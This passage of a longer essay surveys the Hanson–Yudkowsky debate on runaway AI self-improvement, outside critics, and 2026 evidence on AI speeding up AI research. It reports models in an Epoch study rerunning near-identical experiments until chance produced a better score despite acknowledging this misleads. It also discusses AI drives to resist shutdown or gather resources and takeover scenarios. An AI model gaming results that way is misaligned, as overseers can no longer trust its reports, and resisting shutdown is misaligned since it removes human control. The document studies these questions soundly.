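Whether self-improvement runs away depends on two things. A better AI does research faster, but researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so each new improvement takes more work. Let *s* be how many times faster research goes after the AI's ability doubles, and *h* how many times more work the next doubling takes:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × (*h* ÷ *s*)

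Suppose the first doubling takes a year and *s* is 2. Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times more capable, and the time they take depends on *h*.

| Work for each new doubling (*h*) | *h* ÷ *s* | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the last | 1.5 | 12, 18, 27, 41 | 113 years |
| 2 times the last | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 times the last | 0.75 | 12, 9, 7, 5 | 3 years 9 months |
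| the same as the last | 0.5 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |

Yudkowsky argued that a system that feeds its own improvements back into itself should either stall or improve explosively, and that steady growth would require an improbably exact balance. Hanson replied that the economy already contains dozens of loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that they usually add up to steady exponential growth with rare jumps. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which would require at least 66 doublings, or one about every two and a half hours.

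The formula also implicitly assumes that the AI does all the research. Häggström asked why word processors had not caused an explosion, since they help people write the research that leads to better word processors. Writing might be 2 per cent of the work, so doubling its speed would make research only about 1 per cent faster. If the AI did 90 per cent of the work, doubling its speed would make *s* about 1.8. But even an infinitely fast AI could make the whole process only ten times faster, because people would still do the other tenth at the old speed. Foom requires the AI to take over the remaining tasks, and Häggström was not sure that Yudkowsky had shown it would.

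Delays also affect how quickly an AI could improve. In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky noted that without this delay it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Chip factories take years to build, so an AI that depended on new ones would improve slowly at first. He expected an AI to start instead with its own software and existing hardware.

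Whether one project would win depends partly on how fast AI ability grows. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would be about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubled every year, 64 times as capable if it doubled every month, and 67 million times as capable if it doubled every week. This is awkward for Hanson, because in the fast economy he predicted, even a short lead would be a large advantage unless copying sped up as well.

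### Shulman and Miller join in

Carl Shulman, from the Singularity Institute, argued in a guest post that emulation could itself produce a single winner. The first project to succeed could copy its best engineers and run the copies at faster than human speed. The copies could then improve the emulations while rival projects were still recruiting.

In another post, Shulman asked why emulations would put up with the economy Hanson described, in which most would earn just enough to rent the hardware they ran on. Whenever someone trained a more productive copy, it would outbid the older ones, which would lose their hardware and cease to exist. Shulman doubted that huge numbers of fast, intelligent workers would respect property laws if obeying them meant dying. Hanson answered that emulations would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would be reluctant to break those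 laws to rob humans. That gives emulations a reason to keep some laws, but not necessarily the ones that protect people.

James Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, was more interested in what people would do before machines dominated the economy. In 2008, he expected the first human-level machine to be slow and to run on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, funded by people who wanted the prestige. Everyone would then expect cheap versions to follow, and governments would spend trillions on their own Manhattan Projects, too keen to win to worry much about friendliness. The present looks more like Miller's expensive race than a secret breakthrough in a basement, although companies rather than governments have led the spending so far.

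Hanson disliked this way of thinking about technology. He warned that people who believe the winner will take everything have a reason to treat their rivals as enemies, which could start the fight they fear. Yudkowsky replied that a single dominant power need not be bad, because that would depend on its goals.

### Where the two men stopped

Yudkowsky and Hanson each made concessions. As a teenager in 1996, Yudkowsky had argued that if computing speed doubles every two years, and computers start doing the research, the next doublings will take one year, six months and three months. In 2008 he distanced himself from this argument, because nobody can extend such a trend indefinitely and he now expected software to matter more. He also said his kind of reasoning supported only weak predictions, without dates. Hanson granted that long-term trends are only suggestive evidence, and that emulations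 might arrive abruptly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on which evidence should count. Hanson wanted theories that had already worked in other cases, such as models of innovation and growth. Yudkowsky thought these models assumed human researchers with fixed brains, and would fail once that assumption no longer held. In his closing posts, Hanson complained that readers kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, and said he didn't find much there.

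Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm, to debate whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. By Hanson's account, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson didn't make much of this. He now thought the key issue was how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking were. If each was small, a community would find them together, but a few enormous ones could let whoever found them first overtake everyone else.

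Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thought both of them were too ready to accept that superintelligence would come. When the book appeared, he wrote on Econlib (2013) that he saw little reason to expect it and would believe it when he saw it, though he agreed with Hanson that it would arrive gradually if it ever came. He argued that people with high IQs don't keep getting smarter, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

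Commenters quickly found the weak points. A machine may be able to edit its code, whereas clever people can't edit their brains. A process that levels off may still reach far above the human level first. In the table, whether growth stops after ten doublings or continues forever makes little difference to anyone.

### Rival firms, nearly level

Hanson was wrong about how advanced AI would be built. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and machine learning has produced systems that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. He had also praised Cyc, a project that spent decades entering common-sense facts into a database mostly by hand. The systems that succeeded learned from data instead. Astral Codex Ten judged that this made Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008.

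Yudkowsky was right that people would build AI directly, but wrong about how. He had scorned the hope that researchers could get intelligence out of neural networks without understanding how it worked, which is close to what happened. This approach also took more computing than a small team with a clever idea could pay for. According to Our World in Data, the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, and the seven models with the highest estimates come from only four companies.

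No company has pulled far ahead of the others. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that combines many tests, with Google's Gemini 4 close behind. In cybersecurity, the best models with downloadable weights scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Hanson's list predicts this outcome when rivals can learn from one another and sell to the same customers.

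The evidence on insights is more mixed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, but calls computing perhaps the most important resource for research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports him saying that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Better methods can therefore replace a good deal of computing, which favours Yudkowsky.

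But better methods need not come from a few deep ideas about thinking. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Data collection and cleaning mostly improve through the many small steps Hanson described. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards and did not cover the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress.

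### How much AI research does AI do?

Yudkowsky's feedback loop now exists, at least in part. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes AI agents that write code, repair research systems and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the effect at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this.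 According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. UberTool would also have withheld such evidence, but unlike Anthropic, it would not have sold its best tools to the public.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in a comment on a long-running LessWrong page, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed once, in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found acceleration on three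 of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A single jump like this would resemble one of Hanson's rare changes of pace, whereas Yudkowsky's loop should produce further jumps, each sooner than the last.

A newer measurement is harder to explain this way. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it gets any reasoning training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. The change is striking, but it covers one company and less than a year, and the figures alone don't show how much of it AI researchers caused.

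Two experiments tested how well AI systems do research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model under test directed research on eight new problems, while the same separate coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the results with the best human attempt on each problem. They recruited 24 experts, and at least two tried each problem under the same limits.

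Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the experts, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout both periods. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, easily checked results, which much real research doesn't have.

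*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, gave two models the harder task of inventing a new training method, with 3,000 hours of chip time each. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and seems to have been copied from older ideas. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, although they acknowledged in their records that this would mislead. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still failed to match it.

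The two results fit together fairly well. In *TasteVal*, people had chosen the problem and a fixed agent did the programming. The models Epoch tested had to come up with the idea, build it, test it and report honestly on whether it worked, and they failed at several of these steps. By Häggström's reasoning, the steps that people still have to do or check limit how much the rest can speed up research. But Epoch tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye noted that recent models did far better than models would have a year earlier.

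### What would settle the argument?

Nobody knows what *h* ÷ *s* will be once AI can do every part of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR's findings to mean that full self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continued. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. The futurist Naam (2026) made a sceptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, and both sides still use the word "foom".

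Even past software progress is hard to measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some improvements help very little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. If companies keep adding computing power, part of the apparent software progress comes from the larger runs and would stop if computing power stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and has asked them to publish the data needed to check.

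Hanson is ahead on whether one project would overtake the rest, but that depends on how fast AI improves. Rivals a few months apart are close competitors when ability doubles every year. If AI research sped up enough for ability to double every week, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and companies that expected this would have less reason to share what they know.

AI companies still share some information. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed common limits that no laboratory would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and wrote that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, though he saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Such limits can work only while several companies are close enough in capability to hold one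 another to them, and while progress is slow enough for someone to notice a model approaching a limit before it passes it.

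## How did journalists and scientists outside AI respond?

Most of the journalists and scientists who wrote about the singularity in 2007 and 2008 were responding to Kurzweil. They attacked his promise that people then alive might never die, and few mentioned the argument that a badly designed machine could kill everyone. Hanson, by contrast, had argued with Yudkowsky for years and knew exactly which claim he rejected.

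### A special issue about living forever

Hanson's article on economic growth appeared in IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 special report on the singularity. In the same report, Glenn Zorpette, the magazine's executive editor, criticized the singularity's believers in *Waiting for the Rapture* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). The title refers to many American evangelicals' belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven before the world ends. Zorpette wrote that people called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks" because many of its followers hoped to upload their minds into computers and never die. He thought everyone could sense that this was wrong. In his view, the believers gave themselves away most clearly by predicting that the breakthrough would come just early enough to save them.

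Zorpette knew that some versions of the singularity left out immortality, and he complained that a fixation on avoiding death kept people from having a real argument. His own issue did little to provide one. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), Andy Ross's abridgement of the issue, contains eight pieces: the editorial, a profile of Kurzweil and the physicist Neil Gershenfeld, a poll of ten well-known people, and articles by the science journalist John Horgan, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, and Vinge. None of them discusses a machine that does harm because its builders gave it the wrong goals. Ross cut several of the pieces heavily, but it would be odd if he had removed every discussion of that subject.

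A few of the pieces mention conflict between people and machines. Zorpette gave it one sentence, about science fiction in which people become prey. Brooks called the arguments for both utopia and war plausible but far from certain, and thought a takeover was unlikely. In the poll, the software investor Eric Hahn joked that he was not worried about *The Matrix* but hoped the new intelligence wouldn't run Windows.

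The issue also had a chart of who believed what. Bostrom complained in a blog comment that it labelled him a "true believer" who expected the singularity within thirty years, although it correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033. One reader, in the blog post *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008), noticed that the contributors had aimed most of their scorn at immortality, uploading and runaway AI, and concluded that these were distractions from the real issues.

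### What people could hear at the Summits

Speakers discussed the danger at the Singularity Institute's conferences in at least some years. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, attended the 2007 Summit with about 600 other people and wrote *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). He summarised Omohundro's talk on the basic AI drives and saw good reason to doubt that a relentless maximiser would be friendly to people. He also reported a warning from the transhumanist James Hughes about the Storm worm, malicious software that had infected more than 50 million computers and attacked anyone who tried to stop it. Hughes used it to illustrate what a rogue AI might do online.

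Bailey was not satisfied with Hughes's suggestion that only governments should own such machines, as with nuclear weapons, because governments had caused most of the 262 million violent deaths of the 20th century. If nobody could stop people from building AI in secret, he wrote, everyone should support the institute's efforts to build a friendly AI first. Bailey had recently published a book defending biotechnology, so he was a sympathetic listener, but he had heard the argument itself and took it seriously.

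At the 2007 Summit, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general was accelerating. He said world output had grown by about 1.6 per cent a year for a century without speeding up, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. At that rate, output doubles about every 44 years, but each doubling takes as long as the one before. Kurzweil replied that he was mostly talking about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. For example, an Apple II had cost about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far more capable new iMac cost $1,149.

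Other speakers made predictions that sceptics could easily criticise. Peter Voss, who ran a company called Adaptive A.I., said that machines able to do the work of scientists with doctorates would "almost certainly" arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. No such machine existed by 2012 or 2017, when his two deadlines passed.

The 2008 Summit had the theme "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership" and listed IEEE Spectrum among its partners, according to a press release in *Singularity Summit 2008* (Modha, 2008), only months after the magazine had made fun of the whole idea. Horgan gave a talk, and Zorpette moderated a discussion that Modha said he enjoyed. But there seems to have been little about risk. *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008) describes what twelve of the speakers said, partly in Wood's replies to readers, and none of them spoke about danger from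 AI. James Miller, for example, said that people who expected a technological paradise within thirty years would avoid dangerous activities, take more interest in having their bodies frozen and give up learning foreign languages.

Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) listed Yudkowsky among the speakers, but Wood does not mention him. Wood was picking out highlights, so he may have skipped a talk on AI risk. By contrast, in the following year's programme, as copied out by Kittross (2009), the last eighty minutes of the second day were for Yudkowsky on giant risks, a discussion, and Salamon on the safety and ethics of AI.

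Horgan and Kurzweil's 2008 disagreement was again about whether technology would soon make people immortal. Horgan told the audience that progress was flat in many fields, including nuclear fusion, infectious disease, cancer, gene therapy and mental illness. He also said that talking about the singularity in religious terms could damage the reputation of science when it needed public support. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially, but argued that medicine would start to do so as it became a branch of information science.

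### Which objections affect the case for danger?

The objections fall into four kinds. Some seriously weaken Kurzweil's forecast but barely affect the argument that AI is dangerous.

| Objection | If it is right, Kurzweil's forecast | If it is right, the risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot happen | fails | fails only if very capable machines are impossible, and survives if only uploading is |
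| It is centuries away | fails, because he gave a date | survives, but there is much less reason to act now |
| Other problems matter more | may still be true | may still be true, but does not deserve the money |
| It is religion in disguise | loses whatever support came from trusting him | loses whatever support came from trusting its authors |

### "It cannot happen"

*The Consciousness Conundrum* (Horgan, 2008) criticizes a popular estimate of the brain's computing power. If a brain has a quadrillion connections between its cells, and each handles ten signals a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan accepted that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade, and a Japanese machine did so in 2011. But he doubted that the figure measured what a brain does. Brains may also store information in the exact timing of signals. The British neurobiologist Steven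 Rose, who called the claims about uploading minds "pretty much crap", told him that genes and hormones probably take part in the computation as well, which could make the true total many orders of magnitude higher.

This is a strong objection to copying a brain, and it also counts against Hanson, who expected emulations to come first. It doesn't apply to machines that work in some other way. Much of the issue had a similar problem, because Zorpette thought that every version of the singularity depended on a conscious machine. Koch and Tononi devoted an article to whether machines could be conscious, and concluded that they eventually could. But Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being unplugged doesn't depend on the robot being conscious.

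Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, went further than most of the people in the poll. He saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He wrote that being able to imagine something does not make it likely, and listed domed cities and jet packs, which were imagined in his childhood but never arrived. He was right about imagination, but few people would have paid for a domed city, whereas Vinge had argued that every step towards smarter machines brings its owner money or power.

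Pinker later raised an objection that does apply to the risk argument. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he wrote that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that men sometimes want to dominate because evolution shaped them that way, and that intelligence doesn't require this desire. Yudkowsky would have agreed that it doesn't, since he also warned against assuming that machines share human drives. But the argument from basic drives doesn't depend on a wish to dominate. The agents in AISI's test collected accounts because the accounts were useful for finishing a task.

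Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, told IEEE Spectrum that intelligence would never undergo runaway growth, because exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time. He also thought intelligence depends on experience and training as well as algorithms. Yet he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. That expectation is enough for the risk argument, since a machine doesn't have to improve forever to be dangerous. It would also gain experience faster than a person if many copies could learn at once and share the results.

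Brooks gave a more hopeful reason not to worry. He expected people to put the same technology into their own heads and bodies, and so stay ahead of their machines. That would happen only if upgrades for people arrived as quickly as better machines, and so far the machines have improved much faster.

### "It is centuries away"

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Nordmann argued that technological change had slowed. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change.

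Nordmann also made fun of extending trends. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and in 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that this link would be as fast as speech by 2020. But growing twentyfold every four years would give about 1.4 million bits a minute by then, which shows how unreliable such a curve can be. Nordmann pointed out that the curve also left out the exhausting concentration needed to send each bit.

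One of the readers who replied under the article, TomC, began by agreeing that little had changed in his lifetime, but listing examples convinced him otherwise. He also saw that Nordmann had hardly discussed the main question, which is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. A history of accelerating technology would support the idea of a singularity, but the idea doesn't require it.

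Scott Aaronson gave the most thoughtful version of the timing objection in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). Aaronson, a computer scientist who studied the limits of quantum computers, had worked in AI as a student. He guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He thought researchers should first look for easier questions they would have to answer anyway. He compared AI with P versus NP, the great open problem in his field, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He didn't spend his life on that problem either, because researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that came before it.

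Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance for knowledge. He argued that if nobody knew how to build an AI, it would feel very distant whether or not it was. He wrote that atomic energy and aeroplanes had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. Aaronson doubted the history, since physicists in the 1930s understood fairly quickly what a bomb would take. He suspected that their real disagreement was about whether AI had a single "key". He saw it as a problem like cancer, with a million little keys, each opening a door to more keys. Hanson made much the same point against Yudkowsky that autumn.

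Aaronson had read Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk and recommended it to others, and he thought it fine for a few people to devote their lives to the subject, as others do to asteroids. Vladimir Nesov, a Yudkowsky supporter, replied that this was too relaxed, because nobody could be sure AI was centuries away and there would be no second chance. Aaronson said he understood the argument, but asked whether thinking about AI at such an early stage would do much to help anyone get it right. Nesov answered that they didn't know it was an early stage.

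Aaronson was less convincing when he argued that humans could understand superhuman minds. Any ordinary computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so he expected a superhuman mind to be like a human mind running faster. But a mind running ten thousand times faster, the speed he mentioned, would do a year's thinking in under an hour, so people who could eventually understand its plans might still be too late to stop them.

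Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, took the stakes more seriously than most sceptics. In a September 2007 interview, published as *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"* (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008), he said that Kurzweil's future would mean the end of human life and that he would not want to be there. He meant a world of uploaded minds, not machines with badly chosen goals. He called the prophets of this future "overgrown teen-age sci-fi addicts" and thought it was at least centuries away.

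### How the timing looks in 2026

The sceptics have been right about immortality and brain emulation. Modha told the 2008 Summit that his IBM laboratory should be able to simulate a whole human brain at full speed by 2018, and nobody has done it. The sceptics did much worse on AI itself. Marvin Minsky had told Horgan that computers could not tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Koch and Tononi suggested testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a photograph, and wrote that no program came close. Ordinary chatbots can now do both. That doesn't make them conscious, but it shows how quickly AI overcame problems that looked very hard in 2008.

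*The Singularity* (2008), a post on a blog about biology in science fiction, reported that only three of the ten people in the IEEE Spectrum poll expected a singularity within seventy years. Opinion was still divided in 2017, when the magazine asked another group when computers would be as capable as brains. Crowder (2017) reported answers ranging from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years".

Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia now looks far too long, although AI still can't do everything people can. In 2008 he suggested that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a second would clearly be superhuman. A commenter, William Newman, thought this bar was much higher than necessary, because things would get very strange even if machines were only ten times better than people at designing AI.

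Aaronson has publicly changed his mind. He and Yudkowsky recorded a long conversation soon after the 2008 post, and in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* he apologised to readers in case the two had "agreed too much". In 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. By then researchers had powerful systems to study, which partly answered his old question about what anyone could usefully do. On 25 November 2026, after a run of AI results in his field, he wrote on his blog that for the first time he felt a proof about P and NP was not far off.

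In a 2023 interview, Douglas Hofstadter said he expected machines to eclipse human beings soon, and he described the collapse of his earlier beliefs as traumatic. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* collects his remarks from the interview and notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

### "Other problems matter more"

Horgan ended his article by listing problems that engineers and scientists should work on instead, including terrorism, poverty, climate change and AIDS. Nordmann wanted societies to debate the technological changes already under way. Aaronson thought bringing the Enlightenment to the 98 per cent of the world that had missed it would be a reasonable first step. Hahn, one of the three people in the poll who expected a singularity within seventy years, still thought improving the health and education of existing people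 would do more good.

Hahn's answer shows that someone can accept the forecast and reject the priority. But most of the others assumed that the singularity was a fantasy or very distant, so their ranking depended on their view of the timing. Commenters on Aaronson's post pointed out that his complaint would also rule out most other research, including his own. Mitchell Porter, who had studied Yudkowsky's work, argued for a division of labour, which Aaronson had already accepted in principle. The Singularity Institute was spending about half a million dollars a year, so it was taking few engineers away from work on poverty or AIDS. The objection would have been stronger if governments had been about to spend billions on Friendly AI.

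### "It is religion in disguise"

The comparison with religion spread further than anything else in the IEEE Spectrum issue. Sullivan (2008), on a widely read political blog, reproduced only Horgan's closing paragraphs, which call the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeat the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". *Singularity Watch*, in the religious magazine First Things, quoted Zorpette on Kurzweil's hope of living forever. Kushner's *When Humans & Machines Merge* reported that Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called the singularity "a new religion". The Kenyon Review described the singularity as having a God made of all of us, a prophet and an afterlife. The New Atlantis's reporter at the 2009 Summit called Kurzweil the movement's "de facto spiritual leader", but found the event rather conventional, with dry talks and PowerPoint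 slides.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked out the comparison much more carefully in "Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*. He compared popular books by AI and robotics researchers, especially Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Both groups of writers divide the world into good and bad and feel out of place in it. They expect a perfect new world to replace this one soon, and expect people to enter it in purified bodies, which for Kurzweil and Moravec are computers.

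Geraci's pattern fits the Singularity Institute less well. Yudkowsky gave no date, and he expected disaster unless people solved a technical problem first. But a gloomy forecast can also be apocalyptic, since the old stories included damnation as well as paradise. The institute also expected one event to divide history, followed by either extinction or something close to heaven, and thought that a small group who understood this could affect the outcome.

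Believers replied to the comparison with religion in several ways. Yudkowsky said no when Horgan later asked him whether he was religious, in the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) observed that people could find religious parallels in every direction. He said that if tiny networked computers in everyday objects woke up together, the closest match would be animism, the belief that things have spirits. Aaronson used the word "religion" himself, but pointed out that the "Rapture of the Nerds" breaks no known law of physics. His reply is the best of these because it addresses whether the idea could happen rather than what it resembles.

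### When does a belief's origin count against it?

The origin of a belief matters when someone asks us to take their word for it. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* describes the usual suspicion about prophets, with the columnist's "baloney-detection alarm" going off when one puts the biggest event in history within his own lifetime. Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045, when he would be 97, and according to Kushner he was taking 150 pills a day at 61 to live long enough to benefit.

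This suspicion can be a reason to disregard a forecaster's prediction, but it doesn't make the prediction less likely to be true than it seemed before he made it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster wants to live forever so badly that he would predict it nine times out of ten whether or not it was coming. His prediction is no evidence either way, so someone who started with a 10 per cent chance should stay at 10 per cent. Now suppose a calmer forecaster makes the same prediction nine times out of ten when it is true and three times out of ten when it is false. She is three times as likely to make the prediction if it is true, so the same person should move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

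Anyone can check the steps of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot without trusting him, so its merit does not depend on how he arrived at it. But the group's probabilities, such as Salamon's 7 per cent risk and Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of foom, came largely from personal judgement, so outsiders could fairly ask what had shaped that judgement.

Nordmann worried that large projects across several fields force scientists to take one another's claims on trust, even though they are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own fields. Zorpette similarly noticed that the impressive people who talked about uploading minds had usually made their names in fields other than biology or neuroscience.

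Sceptics' wishes could bias their forecasts, as Kurzweil's wish for immortality to come soon could bias his. Hofstadter said in 2007 that he would have been extremely upset if AI had come anywhere near human intelligence, because it would have made him fear that our minds were not deep. He wanted such AI to be far away, which was a reason to give less weight to his estimate that it would take centuries, whatever one thought of his arguments.

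"The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, is the best-known recent criticism based on where these ideas came from. The acronym names a family of movements that includes transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements supply much of the motive for building AGI and descend from 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the movements have kept some of the same discriminatory attitudes, and companies use talk of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability for harm they are already doing.

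It is well documented that Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom came out of the Extropian scene. But people with that background included some who wanted to speed up AGI and others who feared it would kill everyone, so the background doesn't explain which side someone took. It also isn't evidence about whether a capable machine would seek resources.

The history is more relevant to values. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and people who hope to redesign human beings may have an unusual view of that potential. Anyone asked to prioritize preventing this kind of loss over reducing poverty or disease has good reason to ask who defined it.

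Apart from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres argued that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, but nobody can properly test the safety of a machine meant to do everything. Yudkowsky also thought that ordinary testing could not make a superintelligence safe, but he concluded that someone had to find a way to prove its goals would stay good. Gebru and Torres concluded that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and work on well-defined tasks instead.

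## What did AI researchers make of the warnings?

AI researchers were better able than journalists or neuroscientists to judge whether people might lose control of a machine. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers concluded that this was unlikely, but published almost no reasons. The people trying to build AGI disagreed more among themselves, and a few were about as worried as Yudkowsky.

### Twenty-five experts, none from the Singularity Institute

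In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, who taught machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, and Andrew Ng, who later worked on AI at Google and Baidu.

The panel did not include Omohundro, Vinge or anyone from the Singularity Institute. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who discussed the danger in the 2009 edition of their textbook, were not on it either. AAAI asked the members to respond to fears about losing control of intelligent machines, and pointed them to Good, Vinge, popular films and Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with built-in rules of behaviour. Neither these instructions nor the chairs' later report mentions Yudkowsky or Omohundro, although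 both men had published their main arguments in 2008.

The members worked in three groups.

| Group | Chair | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns and control | David McAllester | Intelligence explosion, the singularity, loss of control |
| Shorter-term challenges | Milind Tambe | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, criminal uses of AI |
| Ethical and legal issues | David Waltz | Liability, medical and military decisions, machines that imitate feelings |

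Tambe's group seems to have started with a broader task, since AAAI's page lists the group as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". The chairs published no estimate of when such advances might come.

After months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of moving genes between organisms. Horvitz and Selman wanted to follow that example of scientists taking responsibility, but they thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had recently halted some of their experiments and urgently needed rules, whereas AI was advancing without any such emergency.

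### Comfort without much explanation

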